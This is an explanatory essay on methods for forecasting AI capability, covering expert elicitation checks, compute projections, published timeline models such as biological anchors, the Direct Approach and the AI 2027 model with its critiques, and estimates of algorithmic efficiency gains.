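Statisticians asked experts for more judgements than a fit needs long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In a 1980 method by Kadane and colleagues for ordinary linear regression, the expert makes predictions for a series of hypothetical cases, and least squares reconciles them. Hosack notes in his guide to the software that O'Hagan and colleagues call the use of surplus judgements "overfitting". In machine learning, the word means nearly the opposite: a model has so many parameters that it follows the noise in its data. Elicitation uses surplus judgements deliberately, so that the expert can make corrections where the fit misses them. Hosack treats the distribution that she finally accepts, rather than her raw answers, as the result of the elicitation.

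Feedback can also show experts implications of their judgements that they never stated. Elfadaly and Garthwaite (2020), in *On Quantifying Expert Opinion about Multinomial Models that Contain Covariates*, asked an expert what proportions of diabetes patients in Malta would be on each of five treatments. He compared each of four treatments with the fifth. Their software calculated the five shares that his comparisons implied, which added up to 100%, and he could revise his comparisons until the shares looked right. They report that experts seldom need more than one round.

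Because that method accepts any set of comparisons, the expert can't contradict himself, and a held-out test on those comparisons would have nothing to detect. The feedback is the only check, and it works only if the expert is willing to object. In SaferAI's methodology paper, Murray and colleagues tested this by sending a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given. He argued against all three. A forecaster could test a compute expert the same way, by showing her a curve with one deliberately wrong value and telling her about it afterwards. If she approves that curve, her approval of the real one means little.

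In the running example, useful feedback would include the curve's values at levels the question left out. The curve gives 96% at 10^30 FLOP and reaches 99% at about 10^31.2. An expert who thinks one task in twenty has a wrong answer key would reject the 99% figure, and the forecaster would learn about a ceiling that the expert's five answers did not reveal.

If the expert sees that the curve gives 75% at 10^28 and changes her answer from 60% to 70%, her new answer can no longer be used to test the curve, because the curve influenced it. The forecaster should record her first answers and calculate the errors before showing her any results. He can then give her feedback and use her revised answers to improve the curve. If he wants another test, he can ask about a compute level she hasn't yet considered.

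### SaferAI's consistency checks

SaferAI faced a similar problem with its simulated experts, because nobody knows the true values of most quantities in its risk models. Murray and colleagues therefore checked whether the estimates were consistent with each other. The estimates passed a check for monotonicity, which requires an estimate to move in only one direction as a condition changes. For example, an attack should become more likely to succeed as the attacker becomes more capable, and less likely as the defender becomes better prepared.

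Another check used Cybench and BountyBench, two benchmarks that measure similar skills. For AI models with known results on both, the simulated experts estimated uplift (the increase in risk from attackers' use of AI) separately from each result. The paired estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points, or 5.73% in relative terms, and Murray and colleagues concluded that the simulated experts were internally consistent.

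The evidence on monotonicity became more mixed when the team applied the method to a full risk model, where the simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI model. In the cybersecurity study, Murray and colleagues suggest that the simulated experts may have been swayed by how relevant a benchmark task was to the step of the attack. Alternatively, their judgement of the tasks' difficulty may have been more accurate than the official ranking, in which case the mistake was in the horizontal axis. If the axis is compute instead, an estimate that falls as compute rises is almost certainly an error, because a developer with ten times the compute could still train the smaller model.

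Human experts made mistakes as well. One of SaferAI's nine experts gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline for attacks without AI, which can be caught by comparing the two figures. Another gave the same figure for all the benchmark tasks used for one part of the risk model. Identical answers never fall, so they pass a loose check for monotonicity. They would also pass the held-out test, because answers of 50% at every level of compute, for example, lie exactly on a logistic curve with a slope of zero. The forecaster should therefore check the slope of the curve as well as the errors on the held-out points.

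The agreement between the two benchmarks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same language model produced both sets of estimates. If the model underestimates what attackers can do with AI, both sets will be too low. SaferAI acknowledges in its methodology paper that comparing methods can't rule out that both are wrong. It hopes to register predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people with cybersecurity tasks, so that it can compare the predictions with real results.

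### Coherence and accuracy

The held-out test has the same limitation. It measures whether an expert's answers are coherent, not whether they are accurate. Suppose an expert has no special knowledge of what models will do at 10^28 FLOP but has seen many S-curves. He pictures one and reads off 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The logistic curve predicts his held-out answers with no error. But if models trained with 10^29 FLOP turn out to solve only 30% of the tasks, his answer of 90% will be wrong by 60 percentage points.

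Adding any straight line in log compute to the logits of all five answers changes the fitted line by exactly the same amount, so the errors on the held-out answers stay the same on the logit scale. For example, subtracting 1.10 from every logit delays all progress by one order of magnitude of compute and turns the expert's answers into 4%, 10%, 25%, 33% and 75%. The curve then gives 10% at 10^26 and 50% at 10^28, and the errors are again 0 and 0.69. Any such change alters only the intercept and the slope, the two numbers that determine the forecast, so the test can't detect errors in them, however large.

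Giving more weight to experts with small held-out errors would therefore be a mistake, because it would favour people who imagine a smooth curve over someone who knows about a real obstacle at 10^28 and says so. Seed questions have problems, but they at least test experts against known answers.

Lorenz and Fritz treat their tests of simulated experts as necessary conditions, so failing disqualifies an estimator but passing doesn't prove it reliable. Passing the held-out test is weaker evidence of reliability than passing theirs, because it compares an expert's judgements with each other, while they compared estimates with real benchmark results. Failing it is also weaker evidence against the expert, since the curve family may be at fault, so a failure is a reason to investigate rather than to disqualify anyone.

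A failed test can reveal a typing error, a change of assumptions halfway through the question, or a range too narrow for what the expert believes. It can also show that she expects progress to stall at a particular scale, which a curve fitted to all her answers would smooth over. These problems would distort the forecast even if the expert were right about AI, and the forecaster can find them years before anyone trains a model with 10^28 FLOP.

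An expert who sees all five levels together can adjust her answers until they look smooth, so a pass would be more informative if the forecaster asked about 10^26 and 10^28 a few weeks after the other levels, without reminding her of her earlier answers. The delay would make it harder for her to reproduce a curve she had only imagined for the occasion, although she could still reproduce one she remembered well. Lorenz and Fritz point out that with a language model, the analyst can keep or erase the record of earlier questions, and that erasing it makes the answers more independent but less coherent with each other.

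The other change is to withhold evidence from some of the panel. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation between the simulated panels' estimates and the true results was −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on another benchmark, CyberGym. With the names and descriptions restored, it rose to 0.97 and 0.92, so the good estimates depended on knowledge of the particular systems. A forecaster could tell a random half of the panel only that models solve 10% of the tasks at 10^25 FLOP, and let the other half read the tasks. If both halves drew much the same curve, the experts who read the tasks were probably still relying on a general idea of how such curves rise. If the curves differed, those experts were responding to the tasks, but the forecaster would need results from later models to check whether they had responded correctly.

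## Turning the curve into a dated forecast

A capability curve gives the share of tasks that a model trained with 10^28 FLOP would solve, but not when someone will train that model. To estimate the date, the forecaster also needs a projection of training compute over time.

Suppose the largest training run at the end of 2026 uses 10^26 FLOP, and the largest run grows fivefold a year from then on. Both numbers are invented, though fivefold is in the middle of the recent range. The base-10 logarithm of 5 is 0.70, so after t years

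log10 C = 26 + 0.70t

Training compute reaches 10^28 FLOP when t is 2/0.70, or about 2.9 years, which is late 2029. The fitted logistic curve gives 75% there. Putting the projection into the curve's formula gives the share of tasks as a function of time:

logit(p) = −1.10 + 0.77t

| Years after the end of 2026 | Largest training run | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 25% |
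| 1 | 10^26.7 FLOP | 42% |
| 2 | 10^27.4 FLOP | 61% |
| 3 | 10^28.1 FLOP | 77% |
| 4 | 10^28.8 FLOP | 88% |
| 5 | 10^29.5 FLOP | 94% |

These dates assume that developers keep using end-2026 methods. Better methods would bring them forward.

The expert's own answer at 10^28 was 60%. The curve reaches 60% after 2.0 years, about eleven months earlier than the 2.9 years she expects. If compute only doubled each year, the gap would be about two years, because a tenfold increase would take 3.3 years instead of 1.4. An error in the curve therefore shifts the forecast date more when compute grows slowly.

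At high capability levels, the compute projection becomes the weaker part of the forecast. The logistic curve reaches 99% of the tasks at 10^31.2 FLOP, the Gompertz curve at 10^32.8 and the power law at 10^36.5. If compute grows fivefold a year, these levels are 7, 10 and 15 years away, but 15 years of such growth would multiply compute by 30 billion. A long projection therefore needs a limit on spending. Epoch AI replaces projected spending v with l(1 − e^(−v/l)), where l is the most that the world economy would pay for one training run. The result is close to v when v is much smaller than l, equals 63% of l when v equals l, and never exceeds l.

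### Carrying the uncertainty through

Both the curve and the growth rate are uncertain, and forecasters usually combine them with a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, the computer draws one curve and one growth rate at random and records the date when that curve reaches, say, 75% of the tasks. The forecast is the spread of dates recorded over thousands of runs.

For the curve, the forecaster can reuse the expert's earlier uncertainty, expressed as independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the logits at 10^25 and 10^29 FLOP. For compute growth, the forecaster can assume, for example, that the yearly factor is lognormal, with a median of 5 and an 80% interval from 3 to a little over 8.

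| What varies | 80% interval for the time until models solve 75% of the tasks |
|---|---|
| Only the curve | 2.2 to 3.6 years |
| Only the growth rate | 2.2 to 4.2 years |
| Both | 2.0 to 4.5 years |

The median stays at about 2.9 years, but the interval extends further on the late side, because halving the rate at which log compute grows doubles the time needed to reach a given level of compute.

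Two choices in the simulation affect the spread of forecast dates. First, the simulation draws the growth rate once per run. Drawing a new rate for each year would let fast and slow years cancel out, which makes sense for random fluctuations but not if the forecaster may have misjudged the trend. Second, it treats the curve and the growth rate as independent. If models turn out to be more capable at a given level of compute, developers will probably earn more from them and have more to spend on the next one. Allowing for that link would make both very early and very late dates more likely.

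Ana's and Ben's thresholds are two orders of magnitude apart. If each run draws its curve from one of them, the dates form two clusters about 2.9 years apart, and the median date can fall in the gap between the clusters.

### Dating a milestone

For a milestone-probability curve, the forecaster instead samples a requirement T in each run, the smallest amount of compute that suffices for the milestone. The probability that the milestone is within reach by year t is the share of runs in which C(t) is at least T.

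The performance of existing models is also evidence. One expert spread her probability for the compute needed to pass the threshold evenly over the five orders of magnitude from 10^25 to 10^30 FLOP, which put 60% below 10^28. If models trained with 10^26 FLOP exist and have not passed the threshold, she should drop the 20% she gave to the first order of magnitude. That leaves 40 of the remaining 80 percentage points below 10^28, so her probability for late 2029 falls to 50%.

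*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) presents the best-known model of this kind. It compares a distribution over the compute needed for transformative AI, using 2020 methods, with a projection of the compute a developer could afford. The projection multiplies spending by the amount of compute a dollar buys and adjusts for better algorithms. The distribution combines several comparisons with biology. Three of them assume a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain, and differ in how long the network must act before it gets feedback. Their estimates are about 10^32, 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP. Cotra weighted the comparisons by judgement, because no measurement shows which is right. She gave them 90% of the weight in total and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them are much too low.

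Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that, with Cotra's best-guess inputs, the model gives about a 46% chance that the required compute will be attainable by 2050. Cotra's overall median for transformative AI was 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach bases its compute estimate on a scaling law instead of the brain. A hypothetical judge reads a text and has to decide whether a human expert or a model wrote it. The better the model predicts text, the more the judge has to read. Epoch counts a model as transformative once the judge would need a certain length of text, based loosely on the length of a scientific paper. People need more text than an ideal statistician would, so the forecast includes a slowdown factor, the ratio between the two. The larger this factor, the less compute it takes to train a model that meets the threshold.

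Epoch AI had no reliable data on the slowdown factor or the length of text, so it polled its own staff. The median estimate of the slowdown factor was 53, with 15th and 85th percentiles of about 10 and 290. The 80% interval for the length of text was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process.

The scaling law is based on measured losses, but most of the spread in the compute requirement comes from these polls. The part of the training loss that more compute can remove falls roughly as compute to the power −0.15, using the central values of Epoch's scaling law and splitting compute optimally between model size and data. The length of text a judge needs is proportional to the slowdown factor divided by this removable loss. For a given text length, a slowdown factor ten times as large therefore permits ten times as much removable loss, which lowers the compute requirement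 by about 6.5 orders of magnitude. The requirement changes by more than nine orders of magnitude between the 15th and 85th percentiles of the slowdown poll, and by about thirteen over the interval for text length. Even after Epoch's 5/7 scaling, the slowdown range amounts to about ten years if compute grows fivefold a year.

Epoch also lowers the probability of requirements that past training runs have already met, as in the example of the threshold expert. Its published median for transformative AI is now 2029. When Hadshar ran an earlier version with its default settings, the median was 2036. Between the two versions, Epoch fixed bugs, changed its treatment of the upper bound and revised its estimates of how fast spending grows and algorithms improve. Epoch presents the results as what trend extrapolation implies, not as its staff's overall view.

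### When AI speeds up its own development

In Cotra's model and the Direct Approach, AI has no effect on how fast AI improves. Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model includes such an effect. It sets one compute requirement for AI that can automate 20% of tasks and another for AI that can automate all of them. Between the two, the share of tasks automated rises with effective compute. These tasks include research on chips and algorithms, so automation speeds up that research, which raises effective compute and leads to more automation.

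Both requirements are judgements. Davidson set the higher one, for full automation, in the same way as Cotra. The gap between the two determines how suddenly change comes. If the higher requirement stays the same, a wider gap means that AI starts to help with research earlier and that automation spreads more gradually. With Davidson's settings, the model gave a date of 2040 for artificial general intelligence. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), new data on the growth of compute and algorithms bring that date forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

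*GATE* writes the automation curve out as a formula. Below a starting level S, the share of automated tasks stays at its present value f0. Above the full requirement T it is 100%. In between it follows a straight line in the logarithm of effective compute:

f = f0 + (1 − f0) × (log10 C − log10 S)/Δ

where Δ is the number of orders of magnitude between S and T. If f0 is 10%, S is 10^25 FLOP and Δ is 4.5, this line passes exactly through the three answers that the forecaster used for the logistic curve in the running example, 10%, 50% and 90%. But it reaches 100% at 10^29.5 FLOP, five years after the end of 2026. The logistic curve gives 94% at that point and never reaches 100%. The date of full automation then depends entirely on which shape the modeller chose.

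Epoch sets f0 from today's spending on compute as a share of economic output. No comparable data exist for T or Δ, so users choose their values from a wide range. *GATE* also calculates how much investment in AI is worthwhile as automation spreads, so its projection of compute depends on its capability curve. An optional setting adds investors who are unsure of the curve and learn about it from results. They may invest more cautiously, which slows automation.

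The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, tried to replace the judged requirement with measurements. Its December 2025 model extrapolates METR's time horizon, the length of coding task that AI can handle, as effective compute grows. In the model, a long enough horizon marks the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a leading developer's entire coding staff. Later stages depend on how quickly AI gains research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments.

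METR has measured the horizons of past models, but someone still has to judge what horizon is long enough. For a similar milestone in the group's earlier model, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives Lifland's central estimate as 10 years and Jurkovic's as 1.5 months. These are more than six doublings apart, or over two years at the doubling time they assumed. The shape of the trend is also a judgement. Daniel Kokotajlo, also in the group, prefers a trend in which each doubling of the horizon takes less progress than the one before. Switching to a plain exponential, with his other settings unchanged, moves his forecast for the automated coder five years later, to 2034. If he also assumes that the recent doubling time of about four months will last, the forecast becomes 2030.

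The forecasters then adjust the model's output by judgement. Eli Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. Kokotajlo moved his from 2029 to 2030. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* acknowledges that improvements to the modelling changed the group's views more than new evidence about AI did. With Lifland's median settings, the old model put a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one puts it in December 2031. The group attributes about two years of the difference to a smaller speed-up from early automation, and about one year each to updated estimates, slower growth in compute and staff, and the inclusion of compute for experiments. A correction in January 2026 moved the dates slightly later again. Kokotajlo expects to re-estimate the model's parameters once there is a reliable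 trend in how much AI speeds up coding.

### Other people's inputs

Because these models depend so much on judgement, it is useful to see what they produce with other people's judgements. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on catastrophic risks answered questions over several months, including some on the price of computing, spending on the largest AI experiment and the efficiency of training. Hadshar, working with the Institute, converted the superforecasters' median answers into inputs for Cotra's model.

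| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

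The superforecasters' figures imply that the largest training run grows by about 29% a year and reaches 10^28 FLOP in about 2048, compared with 2029 in the running example. Some of the differences come from the tournament's questions. The tournament asked for the retail price of a chip, whereas Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. It also measured efficiency on one image-recognition task, on which Cotra expected faster gains than in AI generally.

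With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 20% chance of having the required compute by 2050, compared with her 46%. Hadshar did the same with the Direct Approach, replacing its figures for spending and algorithmic progress. After the tournament, the participants also gave their own probabilities of transformative AI.

| Probability of transformative AI by 2070 | Superforecasters | Experts |
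|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model with their inputs | about 35% | not given |
| Direct Approach with their inputs | 53% | 65% |
| Their own answer | 3.75% | 16% |

The superforecasters' own answer is roughly a tenth of what either model gives. Both models already include the superforecasters' expectations of slow growth in spending and hardware, so those expectations are not enough to explain their scepticism. But nobody asked them how much compute transformative AI would take, and both models kept their original distributions for that requirement.

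One explanation is that the superforecasters believe the requirement is far higher. To match their forecast, someone who accepted the rest of Cotra's model would have to put only 3.75% probability on requirements that could be met by 2070, compared with 35% in Cotra's distribution. That 3.75% would be one point on the superforecasters' own milestone curve. However, comments during the tournament suggest that they would not accept the model's assumptions. A forecaster might think 10^32 FLOP is more than enough and still expect no transformation because of regulation, a lack of data or slow adoption.

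The definition affects the forecast. The survey counted AI as transformative only if world output rose by more than 15% in one year, while Cotra's model gives the probability that enough compute is attainable. When asked about artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined partly as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, the superforecasters gave 13% by 2070. That is more than three times their figure for transformative AI, but still far below Cotra's.

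The survey answers also contain contradictions. The median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance of growth above 15% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, though anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The experts gave 16% and 10%. These errors are too small to explain the gap between 3.75% and 35%, but they suggest that the participants had not thought hard about the small probabilities. The comparison also combines the group's median for each input, and that combination may not match anyone's view. A better test would run each person's inputs through the model and compare the result with that person's own answer.

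The gap doesn't show which side is more accurate. By 2023, the price of compute was already outside the superforecasters' 90% range, and the largest training run had cost more than they expected for 2024. These errors are a reason to distrust their inputs. More realistic inputs would raise the models' probabilities and widen the gap. The errors are weaker evidence about how much compute is required, on which Cotra and Epoch had no track record either. Asking for the chance that 10^30 or 10^35 FLOP would be enough, as Kokotajlo had asked his readers, would have shown whether the disagreement was about compute at all.

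### Can anyone validate such a model?

The sharpest criticism of these models concerns the AI Futures Project's first version, from April 2025. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal argues in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that people should base decisions on a model only if it has strong conceptual reasons behind it or fits existing data, and that this one meets neither condition.

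One of the model's two main curves for the time horizon started at 15 minutes and took 4.5 months to double, with each doubling 10% shorter than the last. The doubling times form a geometric series, 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 and so on, which adds up to 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. As titotal points out, this happens before the end of 2029 even if the horizon starts at a nanosecond and a superhuman coder needs a horizon of a trillion years. The latest possible date on this curve depends only on the first doubling time and the 10%, and the model included no range for the 10%.

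titotal also fitted two curves, each with three parameters, to METR's eleven data points. They fit almost equally well, but by 2030 one gives an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. A larger set of six curves, some of which leave out the early data for a plausible-sounding reason, dates superhuman coders anywhere from within a year to never. A third test was a backcast, which runs the model into the past. It implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools speed up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%.

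The model's second method began with a logistic curve for scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a ceiling of about 2.0 and predicted when scores would reach 1.5. They found that moving the ceiling by 0.25 changed the date by around half a year. titotal objects that every ceiling they tried was above 1.5, and that with a ceiling of 1.4, scores would never reach 1.5. The forecasters entered their own date ranges into the simulation, so it did not use the fitted date.

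*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts several of these points but rejects the conclusion. The poor backcast came largely from a bug. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the model should have made research 1.87 times as fast as without AI, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. Fixing this moved the median by about nine months. With other corrections, including some suggested by a second critic, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and his probability for the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The corrected faster-than-exponential curve also fits past horizons much better, which the response attributes to luck, since the team had not run a backcast before publishing.

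Their main defence is that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to start law school has to judge whether AI will change the profession, and refusing to give a number usually amounts to assuming it won't. In their words, "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". They like the six curves but think the right response is to publish more models. They have become more confident in the faster-than-exponential trend. They argue that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which a plain exponential never reaches.

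The two sides disagree partly about how much evidence a model needs. thezvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thinks titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. A backcast exposed the bug, so it was worth running before publication. But a good backcast would settle little, because titotal's two curves both match the past and give completely different forecasts for 2030. The AI 2027 team's defence is also incomplete. A model can make reasoning easier to inspect without making the forecast more accurate, and the team offers only a best guess that extrapolating trends has beaten intuition in the past. The forecast's median moved by more than two years when someone checked the code, so it should not be quoted to the month.

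A forecasting model also predicts time horizons and coding speed-ups for the years before the milestone, which people can check before the milestone arrives. The running example makes a similar checkable prediction, that the best AI model will solve 42% of the tasks at the end of 2027 if compute grows as projected and methods stay as they were. If the result is different, the forecaster can look up how much compute the developer used to see whether the projection was wrong. Any remaining error must come from the curve or from the assumption about methods.

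## Correcting the curve for more efficient algorithms

The forecast of 42% for the end of 2027 assumed that developers would still be using 2026 methods. However, they keep finding network designs, training procedures and data that give the same capability for less compute. The expert's curve still describes what 2026 methods could do, but it will underestimate the capability of models trained with later methods. Better algorithms move the curve to the left.

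### Effective compute

The usual correction is to plot effective compute, which counts the efficiency gained since a base year as extra training compute. If a developer in 2028 can match a 2026 model with a ninth of the compute, then 10^26 FLOP in 2028 is worth 9 × 10^26 FLOP at 2026 efficiency. With the end of 2026 as the base and efficiency growing by a factor of g each year, the fitted curve after t years becomes

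logit(p) = 1.10 × (log10 C + t log10 g − 27)

Without the correction, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP solves 25% of the tasks regardless of the year it is trained. The table shows how three yearly rates of algorithmic improvement would change that figure after two years. The last column gives the time until the model from the largest training run solves 75% of the tasks, if the largest run starts at 10^26 FLOP and grows fivefold a year as before.

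| Yearly efficiency gain | Effective compute of a 10^26 run after two years | Share of tasks it solves | Time until the largest run solves 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 FLOP | 25% | 2.9 years |
| 3 times | 9 × 10^26 FLOP | 49% | 1.7 years |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP | 65% | 1.4 years |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10^29 FLOP | 94% | 0.8 years |

All three rates come from published estimates, and the choice among them matters more than most of the errors discussed so far. At 60 times a year, effective compute passes 10^29 FLOP, the highest level the expert considered, so the 94% figure depends on the logistic shape as well as the rate.

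### How researchers estimate the rate

The rate of about three comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. Its data cover 103 transformers, the design behind almost all current language models, and 127 older models, mostly recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which read text one word at a time. Ho and his co-authors used equations that predict a model's training loss from its size and amount of data. From these they calculated how much more compute an older method would need to reach the same loss as a newer one, a ratio called the compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as efficiency doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8 times a year, which compounds to about 22,000 times over roughly a decade.

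Algorithms and compute improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Parker Whitfill argues that correcting for this might cut the total by about a factor of ten, lowering the yearly rate to a little over two. The estimate also covers only text prediction. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. It lists estimates of 3.5 and 10 times a year for the whole development process, including training after the model has learned to predict text.

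The rate of six comes from a later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which measures capability instead of loss. It derives the rate in four steps.

1. They placed models and benchmarks on a single scale. A logistic curve predicts each score from the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and they fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.
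2. They estimated what compute achieves by itself. Within a family of models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes, capability should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. They had enough data for three families, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average slope, k, was 0.168 units of capability for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, or about 0.39 units for a tenfold increase.
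3. They subtracted the contribution of compute from each model's capability and treated the remainder as the quality of its algorithms. Among the most capable models at each date, this remainder rose by 0.297 units a year.
4. They converted that rise into compute. A gain of 0.297 units is worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The last step makes the estimated rate very sensitive to k. The LLaMA 2 models have a k of 0.20 and imply a rate of 4× per year, while the LLaMA 3.1 models have a k of 0.12 and imply 20× per year. A lower k means that extra compute raises capability less, so better algorithms must explain more of the progress. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to leave it out. Across the three families, with statistical error included, the rate could be from 1× to 50× per year. In the running example, that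 range would put the share solved with 10^26 FLOP after two years between 25% and 93%.

### Catching up with the frontier

Ho and colleagues also used a more direct method, looking for later models that matched an earlier model's capability with less compute. They found that the compute needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 per year, with a median of about 10. They consider this method quite unreliable, since each estimate rests on a dozen models or fewer. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that one comparison would give a yearly reduction factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million.

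Matching an existing capability with less compute is called catch-up progress. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, has estimated that the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Catch-up progress should be faster than progress at the frontier, because a developer who is catching up knows that the capability is possible, can copy published ideas, and can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). The compute used to train the stronger model doesn't count towards the small model's training run. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate because they wanted to know what compute in the final training run achieves. Even so, their estimated rate of progress rose from a factor of 6 a year to a factor of 9 when they followed the models with the most efficient algorithms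 at each date instead of the most capable ones.

Which rate to use depends on whether the forecast is for the largest training run or a smaller one. In the running example, the largest run at the end of 2028 uses 25 times as much compute as a 10^26 FLOP run. A developer who trains with 10^26 FLOP that year is catching up, so a catch-up rate may be right for them. A forecast for the largest run needs the frontier rate, because its developer has no stronger model to learn from. If the two rates differ, using one multiplier for all levels of compute will be wrong for some developers.

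### Are compute and algorithms interchangeable?

Effective compute treats a tenfold gain in efficiency as equal to a tenfold increase in training compute at every scale, so efficiency gains shift the curve sideways without changing its slope.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that compute and algorithms are interchangeable in their study of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the benchmark method of Ho and colleagues on a different numerical scale. They define capability as the exponential of the index and estimate its elasticity with respect to training compute at about 6.5, so 1% more compute raises capability by about 6.5%, or the index by about 0.065 points. A tenfold increase in compute raises the index by 6.5 × ln 10, or about 15 points. Under their assumption, a tenfold gain in algorithmic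 efficiency also adds about 15 points. By the same conversion, the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later Claude Opus 4.8 correspond to about 12 times more effective compute.

The elasticity of 6.5 probably overstates the effect of compute alone, because it comes from a regression across models of different dates, which attributes some of the gains from newer algorithms to compute. Ho and colleagues saw this in their data, where k was 0.22 across all models but 0.168 within families. If the bias is proportionally as large in the index, the elasticity would be about 5, and a tenfold increase in effective compute would add 11 points instead of 15.

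Cunningham and colleagues calculate from the elasticity that AI progress would accelerate without growth in other inputs, such as staff and training compute, only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers at Anthropic have reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. That comes to 9% per point over the 16 points gained since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. They also think the productivity gain per point has been rising. A constant efficiency rate is therefore easier to defend for a two-year forecast than for a ten-year one.

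### When the gain depends on scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested interchangeability by training small models with old and new methods. When they swapped individual components of a small transformer, such as its activation function or optimiser, most changes saved less than half of the compute. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, would give a 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. Even including generous allowances from other studies for better data and other untested methods, the total stayed below 100-fold, far short of 22,000.

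Their explanation is that some gains grow with compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending both trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical scale for notable models in 2023, they estimated that switching to the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350. A better balance between model size and data reduced it by another factor of 3.7, and this gain also grows with scale. With the remaining changes, the total reduction was a factor of 3,360, or about 2.1 per year between 2012 and 2023.

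Suppose the loss falls as a power of compute, with exponent β_old under the old method and β_new under the new one. A model trained with compute C by the new method then has an efficiency gain proportional to C^(β_new/β_old − 1). If β_old is 0.077 and β_new is 0.10, the gain doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. For the running example, the table compares how the curve would change with a ninefold gain at every scale and with a gain that is ninefold at 10^26 FLOP and doubles with each order of magnitude.

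| Training compute | 2026 methods | After two years, equal gain | After two years, gain grows with scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 10% | 24% | 19% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 25% | 49% | 49% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 50% | 74% | 80% |
| 10^28 FLOP | 75% | 90% | 94% |
| 10^29 FLOP | 90% | 96% | 99% |

The equal gain leaves the slope at 1.10. The growing gain raises it to 1.43, so the curve becomes steeper as well as shifting. A forecaster who measured the gain on small models, because they take less compute to train, would underestimate how much the new methods improve large ones.

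Cunningham and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they write that this work shows "conclusively" that the interchangeable model is wrong. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the figure of 350 depends on extending the trends across several orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might scale better than theirs did. They did not test changes in data, and they included no methods from after 2023, such as training for reasoning. Ho and colleagues agree that efficiency gains may depend on scale, but they had too few models at different scales to test this.

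Even if the finding is right, it may not apply to a curve with a 2026 base. The big scale-dependent gain came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, and 2026 models are already transformers. When Gundlach and colleagues compared modern transformers with an imitation of a 2017 one, both improved with compute at nearly the same rate. The advances of the next few years should therefore shift the curve without tilting it much if they are refinements, but should tilt it if one of them is as big a change as the transformer was.

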